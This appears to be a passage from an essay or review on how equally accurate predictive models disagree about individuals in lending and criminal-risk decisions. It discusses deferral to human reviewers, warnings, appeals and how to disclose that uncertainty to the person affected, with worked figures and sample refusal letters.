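They also measured *discrepancy*, the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer switched to a single rival model, and found it was 17%. The two measures can differ widely because different rival models reverse different people's predictions.

*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) did a similar count for rule lists, which are chains of if-then statements. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) compared 100 models whose loss, a measure of error, differed by less than 0.05.

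| Source | Models compared on COMPAS data | People with conflicting predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues, 2019 | Linear models within one point of the best | 44% |
| Marx and colleagues, 2019 | 1,100 linear models from a quicker search | 10% |
| *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, 2022 | Rule lists within one point of the best | 29% |
| *Rashomon Capacity*, 2022 | 100 models with similar loss | 38% |
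| Cooper and colleagues, 2023, as cited by Meyer and colleagues | Decision trees | 69.4% |

The gap between 44% and 10% comes entirely from the method. The quicker search varied only the penalties that keep a model simple, so it missed most of the competing models. Adding models can also raise ambiguity but never lower it, because a person counts as affected if even one model gives a different result. The 2026 paper on the AI Act reports an ambiguity of 52% for a set of more than two million decision trees, and a person could be among the 52% because a handful of those trees gave a different result.

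The 69.4% needs particular care, because Cooper and colleagues were mainly measuring something else. Their *self-consistency* is the probability that two models, trained on different samples of the data, agree about a person. It runs from about 0.5, an even split, to 1. They use 0.75 as a threshold, and with 101 models a person falls below it once 15 of them dissent. The table shows how many people did, with ranges covering the two racial groups or the two sexes that they compared:

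| Data | Logistic regression | Random forests | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 22–23% | 54% | 62–64% |
| Taiwanese credit records | 2–3% | 24–28% | 57–60% |

For nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS data, the random forests, which each combine many decision trees, split about evenly. The share of people affected depends heavily on the type of model. If the bank's data resembled the Taiwanese records, few of its applicants would be affected if it used logistic regression, a simple method that lenders have long used for credit scoring, but more than half would be if it used single decision trees.

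Accuracy also limits how often two models can disagree. They can make opposite yes-or-no predictions about a person only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. On the COMPAS data, even the best linear model was wrong about a third of the time, so another model with an error rate within one percentage point of it could in principle have disagreed with it on 66% of people. If a lender's model were wrong about only 5% of people, a similarly accurate model could disagree with it on at most 11%.

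The Catalan study is the most reassuring of the newer measurements. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 models, and two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts. Most disagreements were about people near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have increased agreement. Every model had to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, and all of them had similarly small differences in error rates between groups, which left fewer models to choose from.

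### Does disagreement make a refusal arbitrary?

The bank happened to use one of the 13 models that refuse the applicant. With a different random seed, she might have got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues regard all the models in such a set as equally justified, so the bank can't defend its refusal just by citing its model's quality. Marx and colleagues conclude that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should be able to contest them and have a say in that choice.

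Meyer and colleagues describe a legal version of this argument, made by Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas. American credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, and a lender may struggle to explain why it needed a model that refuses an applicant when an equally accurate one would have approved her. The reasons in the refusal letter are also less informative than they look, because another model might have supplied reasons for approving her.

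The bank can reply that it has to use some model, that any cut-off separates people who hardly differ, and that loan officers disagree with one another too. If 20 models are equally good, it is hard to see how using one of them wrongs anybody. Approvals can also depend on which model the bank uses. An applicant whom 13 models approve and 7 refuse gets her loan through the same kind of luck, but she will not appeal the decision.

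The bank also can't always settle on a single model by adding another criterion. Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie on the COMPAS data by looking for the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, but 102 models still remained.

The bank's reply is weaker when every bank uses the same model. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose argument Meyer and colleagues summarise, point out that one employer's odd criteria do little harm as long as other employers use different ones. If five banks each drew a model independently from sets like the one above, the probability that all five would refuse the applicant would be $0.65^5$, or about 0.12. If they all bought the same model, it would be 0.65. The reply is also weaker if luck plays a larger part in decisions about some groups. In data on violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions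 for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

A decision-maker that has to act despite doubt can adopt a rule for settling it. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because prisoners automatically get what a successful objection would have won them. The rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged to 27.8%, from an average of 43% for single models trained only for accuracy, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31.1%. Singh and Castillo argue that doubt should favour the accused, since the prisoner is the one harmed when a prison overestimates the risk.

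A bank could similarly approve anyone whom at least one model approves, but it would pay for the extra defaults itself. The result would also depend on an arbitrary choice of how many models to build. With more models, it is more likely that at least one approves, so an applicant whom all 20 models refuse might get a loan if the bank built two million.

How much the split should help the loan applicant depends on why the models disagree. If they all score her between 0.57 and 0.63, she is a borderline case. If her real probability of repaying is 0.58, the bank would expect to lose only 0.05 by lending to her ($0.58 - 0.42 \times 1.5$), compared with the 1 it earns on a repaid loan. The bank could afford to approve her, but she can't show that refusing her was a mistake. If the scores run from 0.30 to 0.90, the bank doesn't really know how likely she is to repay, and a refusal based on one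 model is much harder to defend.

The split doesn't prove in either case that she should get the loan, because 13 equally good models refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues treat it as evidence as strong as a corrected file, which seems too generous. A corrected file leads to a new decision under the bank's own rule, whereas a split shows that the decision depends on which model the bank picked. This dependence is a good reason for someone to review her case and look at evidence the models never had, such as a signed job contract.

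## What should a system do when it is unsure?

When 13 of a bank's 20 models reject an applicant and 7 approve her, the bank still has to decide what to do. It can hesitate in three ways, which catch different mistakes and make different people wait. First, the system can *abstain*, which means giving no decision because the case is too uncertain, or *defer*, which means passing the case to a person. Second, the bank can use the system's score but slow down the loan officer who acts on it, for example with a warning. Third, the bank can make the decision but wait before putting it into effect, so that the applicant has time to object.

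### When to hand a case to a person

Suppose it costs 100 to refuse someone who would have repaid, 150 to approve someone who defaults, and 40 to have a person review the case. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer never makes a mistake. For an applicant whose probability of repaying is $p$, the expected costs are:

- refuse: $100p$
- approve: $150(1-p)$
- review: $40$

Refusing and approving cost the same at a score of 0.60, which is the bank's cut-off. The system should decide alone only when refusing or approving costs less than 40. Refusing costs less than 40 at scores below 0.40, and approving does at scores above 0.73 ($1 - 40/150$). Between those scores, the system should defer. It should defer on the applicant with 0.58, because refusing her costs 58 on average and approving her costs 63. The applicant with 0.05 gets an automatic refusal, at an expected cost of 5.

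The band depends on whose losses the bank counts. If a wrongful refusal means the applicant loses a house, and the bank raises the loss it assigns to that error from 100 to 200 to reflect this, the cut-off falls to 0.43 and the band runs from 0.20 to 0.73.

The engineer C.-K. Chow worked out the general rule in 1957. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which either kind of error carries a penalty of 1 and declining to decide carries a penalty of $c$. The system then declines whenever $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$. The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If $c$ is 0.2, the system should decide the case itself whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. A model can therefore be somewhat inaccurate without sending the wrong cases to a person, as long as it places each case on the correct side of both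 boundaries.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer reaches the wrong answer with probability $e$, a review costs $40 + e[100p + 150(1-p)]$, and the band shrinks:

| Reviewer is wrong | Scores worth deferring |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| 5% of the time | 0.46 to 0.69 |
| 10% of the time | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| 15% of the time | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| 17% of the time or more | None |

At a 15% error rate, the applicant with 0.58 is already just outside the band. Deferring her therefore makes sense only if the bank can find someone who can tell, about 85% of the time, whether a borrower like her will repay, which is hard to do. If 0.58 is accurate, an officer who reads the same file perfectly will also arrive at 0.58, and the bank will have spent 40 without learning anything new.

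The value of a review therefore depends on what the reviewer can find out. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is justified only when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. In the earlier example of 100 applicants with identical files, 16 of the 20 with a permanent job contract would repay, as would 42 of the other 80. An officer who asks about contracts, approves the 20 and refuses the rest reduces the expected cost per applicant from 58 to 48. That saving of 10 doesn't justify a review costing 40. The bank would do better to ask about contracts on its application form.

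*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, for cases in a region where the right answer is unclear, from *novelty rejection*, for cases unlike anything in the training data. Reviewers can help more with novel cases, but the band from 0.40 to 0.73 catches only ambiguous ones. An applicant who has just moved from abroad and has no local credit history might score 0.85 or 0.20, outside the band, because the model is extrapolating. The bank needs a separate check to detect such cases, such as measuring how widely an applicant's scores vary across its 20 models.

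Handing the whole case to a person can also waste information that the model uses. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a system reads a patient's vital signs and a doctor hears the patient's history. The diagnosis depends on both, so letting only the system or only the doctor decide each case will sometimes produce a wrong diagnosis, while a model that receives the doctor's finding as an extra input gets every case right. The bank could similarly ask its officer to find out about a job contract and enter the answer, but only if it has a model trained to use that information.

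### Withholding the score or adding a warning

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider an official who normally sees the system's prediction before deciding. Under *selective abstention*, the system withholds its uncertain predictions and the official decides those cases unaided. Under *selective friction*, the official sees every prediction, but the uncertain ones carry a yellow flag. The paper applies both to consumer credit and to predictions of reoffending. (A version from 2025 used content moderation as its second case.)

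It measures uncertainty by entropy, which peaks at a probability of 0.50 and falls equally on both sides. That suits a decision-maker whose two kinds of error are equally bad. The bank's errors have unequal costs, so entropy would flag the wrong range of applicants. A threshold that started flagging applicants at 0.40 would stop at 0.60, and those between 0.60 and 0.73 would get loans without the review that the bank's costs justify.

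In the credit case, abstention discards useful information, since even a doubtful score can make an officer's judgement more accurate. Friction keeps the score, but Sargeant and colleagues worry most that an officer who sees the flag will refuse an applicant whom the model would narrowly approve. The officer may have information the model lacks, or may be using the flag as cover for prejudice. A 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of judges setting bail found that about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. Sargeant and colleagues cite it as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random, but it is only a reason for caution about loan officers, because it didn't study them.

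In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to add friction to judges' use of COMPAS reoffending scores. It allowed the scores in sentencing, provided the score wasn't the sole basis for the sentence and the report carried five written warnings about the tool. Critics doubted that the warnings would help judges much, because few judges know how to evaluate such a tool and the score influences them once they have seen it. The warnings also appear on every report, so judges can't use them to identify which scores are doubtful.

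Stronger kinds of friction force the official to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people engage with the system's explanation instead of simply accepting its suggestion. In their experiment with 199 people, people using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who got ordinary explanations. But they also followed fewer correct ones, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. The designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three interventions of this type didn't reduce the influence of biased recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

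Asking officials to commit to a view before they see the output looks more promising. In two experiments on legal judgements, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people came closer to what the testimony supported if they judged before seeing a mistaken AI assessment. Seeing a correct assessment first seemed to help in one experiment, but the larger one found no significant benefit, so delaying the output may do little harm. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, acknowledges a risk that people will cling to their first answer when good advice arrives.

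An officer can also put off a decision by asking for another document, but seeing a score may discourage that. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer difficult questions. Once they could consult an AI tool, they almost never declined, even in a version where all the tool's answers were wrong. This counts against friction, because friction always shows the officer the prediction.

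Abstaining on some cases can also change how readily people accept the system's advice on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser gave some participants no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, people who considered themselves financially expert accepted it 53% of the time if the adviser had sometimes abstained and 38% if it hadn't. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The advice was always sound, so greater acceptance was good in this experiment. It might not be at the bank, because a seasoned officer who sees the system abstain on difficult cases may trust it more on the others, including those where it is confident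 and wrong.

Friction can also deprive the applicant of the right to contest a decision. In Britain, that right applies only when no human was meaningfully involved, so a bank could point to the yellow flag as evidence that its officer was involved, even if the officer agrees with the model every time. Sargeant and colleagues would have the bank log how uncertain each prediction was, whether it triggered a flag, and why the officer agreed or disagreed.

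### Who ends up in the uncertain group

Suppose two applicants come from groups in which 80% of borrowers repay. The bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers like the first applicant but only 25 like the second. The usual 95% margin of error puts the first group's repayment rate between about 78% and 82%, and the second group's between 64% and 96%. If the bank defers whenever that range extends below 73%, it approves the first applicant at once and sends the second to an officer, although both are equally likely to repay.

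*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a general problem with using a confidence threshold to decide when a system should abstain. The system abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be the minorities that fairness methods are supposed to protect. In lending, past discrimination can make the problem worse by leaving people with patchy credit histories.

Whether deferral harms these applicants depends on what would have happened otherwise. Applicants scoring between 0.40 and 0.60 would have been refused, so a review gives them a second chance they didn't have to ask for. Those scoring between 0.60 and 0.73 would have received a loan that day. They now have to wait, and the result may depend on which officer reviews their file.

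If the system abstains and nobody takes over the decision, the applicant gets nothing. Meyer and colleagues observe that proposals for abstention rarely explain what happens next, and that abstaining on a loan application in effect denies it. An applicant from a small group could then be as creditworthy as others and still lose the loan because the bank has too few records of people like her. An organisation could instead make the favourable outcome its default. When Meyer and colleagues asked members of the public how to settle cases where two models disagree, people preferred to leave the decision to a human expert and liked a random choice least.

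A bank could also abuse the rule by deliberately deferring decisions on people it would rather not serve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of this *strategic abstention*. "Your application needs further review" sounds neutral, and applicants who give up waiting are not counted as refusals.

A deferral threshold can affect groups about equally. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict pupils' answers on a learning platform and abstain about 20% of the time. The rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils who gave no gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes this rise to the difficulty of those predictions and doesn't treat it as unfair. Organisations have to measure these rates for their own systems. They should also measure refusals and waiting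 times after deferral, because reviewers can treat groups unequally even when deferral rates are equal.

Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination under British law, because uncertainty depends on many things besides race or sex. It could still be indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The bank would then have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to reduce errors and that it had no less discriminatory option. Sargeant and colleagues suggest several such options, including recalibrating the model, using different thresholds for different groups, and replacing abstention with friction. Setting thresholds by race or sex, however, might itself be direct discrimination, which the law hardly ever excuses. The researchers prefer friction on legal grounds, because everyone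 goes through the same process, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

### Holding a decision back

Pausing a decision helps when the decision would take something away. If an agency wants to stop someone's benefits, waiting a month leaves them with an income while they object. Pausing a loan refusal doesn't help in the same way, because the applicant still has no loan during the wait. The most the bank can do is keep the application open at the same interest rate.

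In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state stopped welfare payments, since people might have nothing to live on while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before the full hearing, partly because those benefits didn't depend on financial need and people who won would receive the payments they had missed. Much like the bank's rule for deferral, the *Mathews* test weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and how far additional safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government.

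Suppose an agency plans to stop a benefit of 1,000 a month and has a 20% chance of being wrong. Waiting a month costs the agency 800 on average, if it never recovers the money from people who weren't entitled to it. Stopping the benefit immediately is worse only if losing a month's income does more than 4,000 worth of harm to someone who was entitled to it ($0.20 \times 4{,}000 = 800$). The harm is probably greater than that for a family that would be evicted, but probably not for someone with savings who later gets back pay.

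When a platform is unsure about a post, both hiding it and leaving it up can do permanent damage. If the platform hides a post about tomorrow's protest and takes two days to review it, the review comes too late. If it leaves up a post containing somebody's home address, it can't undo the exposure. For each uncertain post, a platform therefore has to consider which mistake it could still repair, instead of applying one default to all of them.

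A pause before a decision takes effect can also protect people from mistakes the system makes with high confidence, because it doesn't depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty. It works only if people receive a notice, understand it and object in time.

### Review before the decision or only on appeal?

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) uses mostly medical examples to argue that people should review a decision only when somebody appeals it. Expert reviewers are scarce, and the paper argues that involving them from the start can make decisions worse because human judges are less reliable than algorithms. It also argues that the person affected knows things about her own case that a reviewer checking every output would miss.

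One of their examples is an algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney transplant partly by their distance from the donor. That usually makes sense, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a patient there would face unusually long waits, so a reviewer might make an exception. Psychologists call such a fact a *broken-leg cue*, after Paul Meehl's example of a professor who goes to the cinema every week, as a formula predicts, until he breaks his leg. The cue is too rare for the formula to include, so the output shows no sign of uncertainty. A rule that defers uncertain cases would therefore miss the mistake, but an appeal could catch it.

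Shavell (1995) makes an older, economic case for appeals in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. He argues that people who lose a case often know whether the decision was mistaken. Letting them start the appeal uses this knowledge at low cost, because the higher court hears only some cases. A fee can further discourage appeals against correct decisions. Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 to an applicant, and appeals succeed for 70% of wrongly refused people and 5% of rightly refused ones. An appeal is then worth 700 to a wrongly refused applicant and 50 to a rightly refused one, so a fee of 100 should deter only the latter.

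*A Comment on the Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) objects that Shavell treats judges as automatons. If only wrongly refused people appealed, a sensible reviewer would approve every appeal without reading it, and then everyone would appeal. The fee also works only if a wrongly refused applicant has 100 to spare and knows that she is right. Cohen and colleagues discuss fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear, but also free appeal assistants and a reward for people who win. They think the right choice depends on how well people can judge the merits of their own case. They also admit that there is little direct evidence comparing ways of involving people.

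In the earlier example, the bank refused 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly by its own standard, and appeals corrected 70 of those errors with 280 reviews. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 scored between 0.40 and 0.60, including 400 of the wrongly refused, and an officer reviews all 3,000 before any appeals. Officers have only the file, so suppose they correct 35% of the errors they see, half the rate on appeal. They would correct 140 errors, twice as many as appeals did, but with more than ten times as many reviews. If the remaining wrongly refused people then appealed at the same rate as before, another 60 would get their loans.

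If each review costs 40, correcting one wrongful refusal costs the bank 160 through appeals and about 860 through early review. The bank counted a wrongful refusal as a loss of only 100, so a bank that considered only its own losses might offer neither appeals nor early review.

| Mistake | Early review of uncertain cases | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at 0.58 because of a repaid car loan | Only if the officer asks about the loan | Yes, if she sends the receipt |
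| Refused at 0.50 despite a permanent job contract, and gives up | Only if the officer asks about the job | No |
| Approved at 0.70 and will default | Possibly | No, because nobody appeals against getting a loan |
| Refused at 0.15 because of a court judgment against a namesake | No | Yes, if he finds out and appeals |
| Refused at 0.15 for the same reason, and gives up | No | No |

With both kinds of review in place, 800 of the 1,000 errors still stand. In about 560 of them, the score was below 0.40, too low to mark the decision as uncertain. Some confident errors can't be seen by looking at one appeal alone. Cohen and colleagues mention a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their needs. Black patients had cost less to treat, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for equally ill white patients. A model can make this error even when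 it predicts costs accurately and confidently. Reviewers might notice the error only when they see many cases together, which is why Cohen and colleagues suggest consolidating appeals.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Software flags suspicious cases for a person to correct, and unflagged cases can still get an ordinary review. When the software's chance of catching a detectable error fell from 80% to 60%, 25 jurisdictions still met their target, compared with 24 when the reviewers' success rate fell by the same amount. Missed flags did slightly less damage because ordinary review could still catch those errors, whereas a flagged case that a reviewer got wrong received no second check. Some kinds of error went unflagged even when the software caught every error it could detect.

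Random checks of confident refusals would give the bank a similar safeguard. A 1% sample of the 7,000 people refused with scores below 0.40 would contain 70 people, about six of them wrongly refused. The bank would have to trace the causes of those six mistakes to find the other 594 or so people it had wrongly refused.

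## How can uncertainty be shown to the person affected?

When a bank defers a doubtful case or checks a sample of its refusals, it doesn't tell applicants what it learns about uncertainty. Jin and Salehi note that several research groups have proposed giving people measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of other outcomes, to help them contest a system's output. In the loan case, the bank could disclose at least six things.

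### What a notice could disclose

The table uses the refused applicant's figures, with a margin of 0.08 around her score.

| Disclosure | What she learns | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cut-off: 0.58 against 0.60 | She narrowly missed | She may think that a near miss is probably a mistake |
| Range around the score: 0.50 to 0.66 | A reasonable estimate could have fallen on either side of the cut-off | She may think the range allows for errors in her file |
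| Comparable models: 7 of 20 approve her | The refusal depended partly on which model the bank used | She may read 35% as her chance of winning an appeal |
| Missing or doubtful data: an unconfirmed car loan | What to check and what to send | She may assume that the rest of the file is right |
| Whether a person reviewed the case and disagreed with the score | Who decided, and whether anyone at the bank had doubts | The "review" may have been a single click |
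| Reversals: 79 of 280 appeals succeeded | Appealing is not hopeless | Her own chance may be much higher or lower |

The range and the count of models don't reveal errors in the file. The bank refused one man at 0.15 because of a court judgment against someone with the same name. It could truthfully tell him that his range was 0.12 to 0.18 and that none of the 20 models approved him, and he would probably give up. An ordinary letter that mentioned the judgment would help him more than one that gave only these numbers.

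A distance from the cut-off can also go out of date. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that advice based on one model may become invalid when the organisation updates it, possibly after the person has acted on the advice. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe a related problem, *update opacity*, in which users can't understand why the same input now gives a different output. The letter should therefore name the version of the model. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, recommend that firms keep dated versions so that they can judge a contested decision by the model that made it. They also show that a comparison between equally accurate models depends heavily on who picks the models, which is a reason for the bank to fix its 20 models before anyone opens her file.

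The reversal rate needs to be broken down by whether people sent proof of an error. Suppose 280 people appealed. Of the 60 who sent proof, 48 won, and of the other 220, 31 won. The overall rate of 28% is far too low for the woman with the receipt, whose group won 80% of the time, and about twice as high as it should be for someone with no proof to send, whose group won 14%.

Information about human review also has to be specific. Contestability summarises a comment by Kerry Thornhill on Colorado's draft rules. The comment separates the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. If a loan officer thought an applicant deserved a higher score but refused the loan because of a rule against lending to people in temporary jobs, the applicant would waste her appeal by arguing about the score.

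A letter with all six disclosures would contain three percentages that are easy to confuse. The applicant's estimated chance of repaying is 58%, the share of models that approve her is 35%, and the share of appeals that succeed is 28%. Without further assumptions, none of these is the chance that the refusal was wrong.

### Numbers, words and pictures

How well she understands any of this depends on the format. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how people read uncertainty in fields such as medicine and weather forecasting. In a 2010 survey it cites, 20% of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk, and almost 30% could not do so for 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A bank writes to everyone it refuses, so many of its readers would not understand a letter that relied on "0.58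 against 0.60".

A frequency such as "7 of 20 comparable models would have approved you" is more concrete, but people misread frequencies too. Ratios with bigger numbers sometimes seem larger, so 35 of 100 can look better than 7 of 20. People also tend to overestimate small probabilities, which could give false hope to someone approved by 1 model in 20. Bhatt and colleagues recommend using the same denominator, preferably a power of ten, and describing both outcomes. The bank should therefore add that 13 models would have refused her, since giving only one of the numbers would slant the message.

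Describing uncertainty in words takes the least effort to understand and particularly helps people who struggle with numbers, but readers interpret the same words differently. When the UN's climate panel wrote "very likely", it meant a probability above 90%, but the public took it to mean about 60%. "Borderline" is also ambiguous unless the bank defines it, for example as a score within 0.05 of the cut-off. The bank also decides how wide that band is, and could make it so narrow that it rarely has to call a decision borderline.

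An icon array of 20 squares with 7 shaded shows how many of the 20 models approved her, but not whether the other 13 narrowly refused her or gave her very low scores. An error bar shows a spread, but readers can't tell what an unlabelled one represents because designers have used error bars for several different statistics. A plot with a dot for each model's score and a line at 0.60 would show both how many models approved her and how much their scores varied. Bhatt and colleagues cite a study in which people judged probabilities more accurately from a similar plot than from a smooth curve, but that study was about transit information. They advise testing any design on the people who will use it.

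### Two letters about the same refusal

An ordinary letter that gives the main reasons, as American law requires, might read:

> Thank you for your application of 3 March. We cannot offer you a loan. Our main reasons are:
>
> - your debts are high relative to your income
> - your credit history is short
>
> We used information from a credit bureau. You can ask the bureau for a copy of your report and dispute any errors in it.

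Even this short list depends on how the reasons were chosen, and a different method might have put a different reason on it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three established tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects a model, and proves that any two of them can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

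A letter that showed uncertainty and linked it to grounds for appeal might read:

> We have refused your loan application of 3 March. Software made the decision, and nobody at the bank has reviewed it. Our model (version 4.2) put your chance of repaying at 58%, and we lend to people above 60%. Your refusal was borderline, which means within 5 points of that cut-off. Of the 20 equally accurate models we compared, including the one we used, 7 would have approved you and 13 would have refused you. These figures assume that your file is correct. The main reason for your score was high debts in relation to income. Your file lists a car loan with 6,000 dollars outstanding and no payments since last June, but we have not confirmed this with the lender. We have no information about how long your job will last. You can appeal free of charge until 3 June. If you send proof of an error in your file,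 we will correct it, run version 4.2 again and approve the loan if you score above 60%. If you send information we missed that affects whether you can repay, such as a permanent job contract, a loan officer will make a new decision. Because the models disagreed, you can ask a loan officer to review your case even if you have nothing to send. Last year, 48 of the 60 people who sent proof of an error won their appeals, as did 31 of the 220 others.

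The second letter shows the applicant that the bank thinks she still owes money on her car. She can send the receipt, and she knows what the bank has promised to do with it. Her corrected score of 0.64 gets her the loan. With the first letter, she would have to guess that "high debts" meant the car loan, get a report from the bureau, dispute it, and hope the bank would reconsider her application. The second letter also gives the woman with the job contract a reason to mention it, and shows someone with no new evidence that an appeal is possible but unlikely to succeed.

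Most of this comes from the sentence about the car loan and the bank's promise to rerun the model. The numbers help her decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and they give her the third ground for one. If the bank could add only one thing to its ordinary letter, it should add the data it relied on.

Parts of such a letter already exist. American lenders disclose credit scores, and large platforms publish figures on reversed decisions. The research on the other parts consists of prototypes, design workshops and proposals, so it doesn't show how real letters would work.

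### Showing the seams

Designers usually try to make technology *seamless*, hiding its gaps and mismatches so that people can use it without thinking. A *seamful* design deliberately reveals some of them. A standard example is a map of where the Wi-Fi in a space is strong or weak, which helps people decide where to work. *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms* (Eslami and Karahalios, 2019) applies the idea to algorithms whose workings users can't see. The paper's interfaces prompt people to engage with the algorithm and gain "some overall, but not necessarily certain, understanding" of it.

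One of their prototypes, FeedVis, let Facebook users compare their filtered News Feed with an unfiltered one. *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* reports that participants were most upset when posts by close friends and family were missing, and had often read a social meaning into their absence. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as before, but they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it. A refused borrower needs more than a feeling of control, because she can't change the refusal herself the way a Facebook user can adjust a feed.

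*Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), a dissertation by the same Eslami, reports that explaining more about how a review-filtering algorithm made a decision improved people's understanding of the decision but didn't change whether they agreed with it. That result is acceptable for a letter about appeals, because the applicant needs to understand the refusal well enough to dispute it, and the bank doesn't need her to agree with it.

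*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a loan application. Software rejects Ahmed, a good customer, and the loan officer, Nadia, sees nothing odd in its explanation. The software dates from 2020, when applicants could have at most three active loans. New regulations raised the limit to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia had known that the software predated the change, she could have sent the case for manual review.

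Ehsan and colleagues tried a method for finding such seams with 43 AI practitioners and users. Participants imagined a failure, asked what designers might do to cause it, and wrote down the gap between what the designers expected and what could happen. They then chose to show only the seams that helped the user act on the output, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to another purpose. By that test, the letter above can leave out the range of 0.50 to 0.66, because the count of models already gives the applicant the same ground for a review. The "user" in this study was the loan officer, though. Ahmed himself would need a sentence such as "our software allows three active loans and you have four", which he could compare with the current rules.

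*Designing with Uncertainty* (Delacroix, 2025) is about conversational interfaces to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Delacroix wants these systems to express uncertainty as an invitation to explore. She separates epistemic uncertainty from *hermeneutic* uncertainty, which remains because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. Her proposed *ensemble interfaces* would show people the separate outputs of several models, trained on different data or with different settings, instead of an average. People could then see the value judgements behind the differences.

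The count of 7 and 13 is a basic version of this, and a fuller one would explain why the models disagree. If the 7 gave more weight to steady income and the 13 to existing debts, the applicant could argue about which should matter more. If the models differed only in their random seeds, she would have nothing to argue about, and showing her each output would add clutter. An online version of the letter could also let her delete the car loan from her file and see how many of the 20 dots crossed the line.

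Some doubts can't be measured on a scale. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) suggests a "contestability indicator" for a teacher who uses AI feedback on a pupil's essay. It would mark which comments concern writing technique and which rest on culturally disputed interpretations. A bank could similarly mark the car loan as a fact to check, the 58% as an estimate and the 60% cut-off as its own choice. Applicants would then see that the cut-off is open to dispute, even if the appeal form has no place for that complaint. Delacroix and colleagues think professional communities, not just system designers, should work out how to express such doubts. Debt advisers would be good candidates to do this for loan letters because they see many refusals.

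### Objections to disclosure

A bank may fear that applicants who know the cut-off will manipulate their applications to get past it. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) models an alternative in which the decision-maker keeps its rule hidden and recommends actions that improve people's real qualifications. This suits someone planning her next application, but it would help the refused applicant only if the bank happened to advise her to pay off the car loan she had already paid off. A better answer to the bank's fear is that, under the second letter, she gains only from what she can prove, and knowing that she is 2 points short doesn't help her forge a receipt. A bank that was still worried could give the 5-point band and leave out the exact score.

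The objection that the figures are falsely precise is stronger. With only 20 models, the 95% margin of error around 35% runs from about 14% to 56%. With 200 models and the same split, it would run from 28% to 42%, so the bank should either build more models or write "about a third". But leaving the figures out doesn't make the letter more accurate, because a bare refusal can look completely certain. If the bank has no reliable number, it can express the uncertainty in words, such as "we have not confirmed this".

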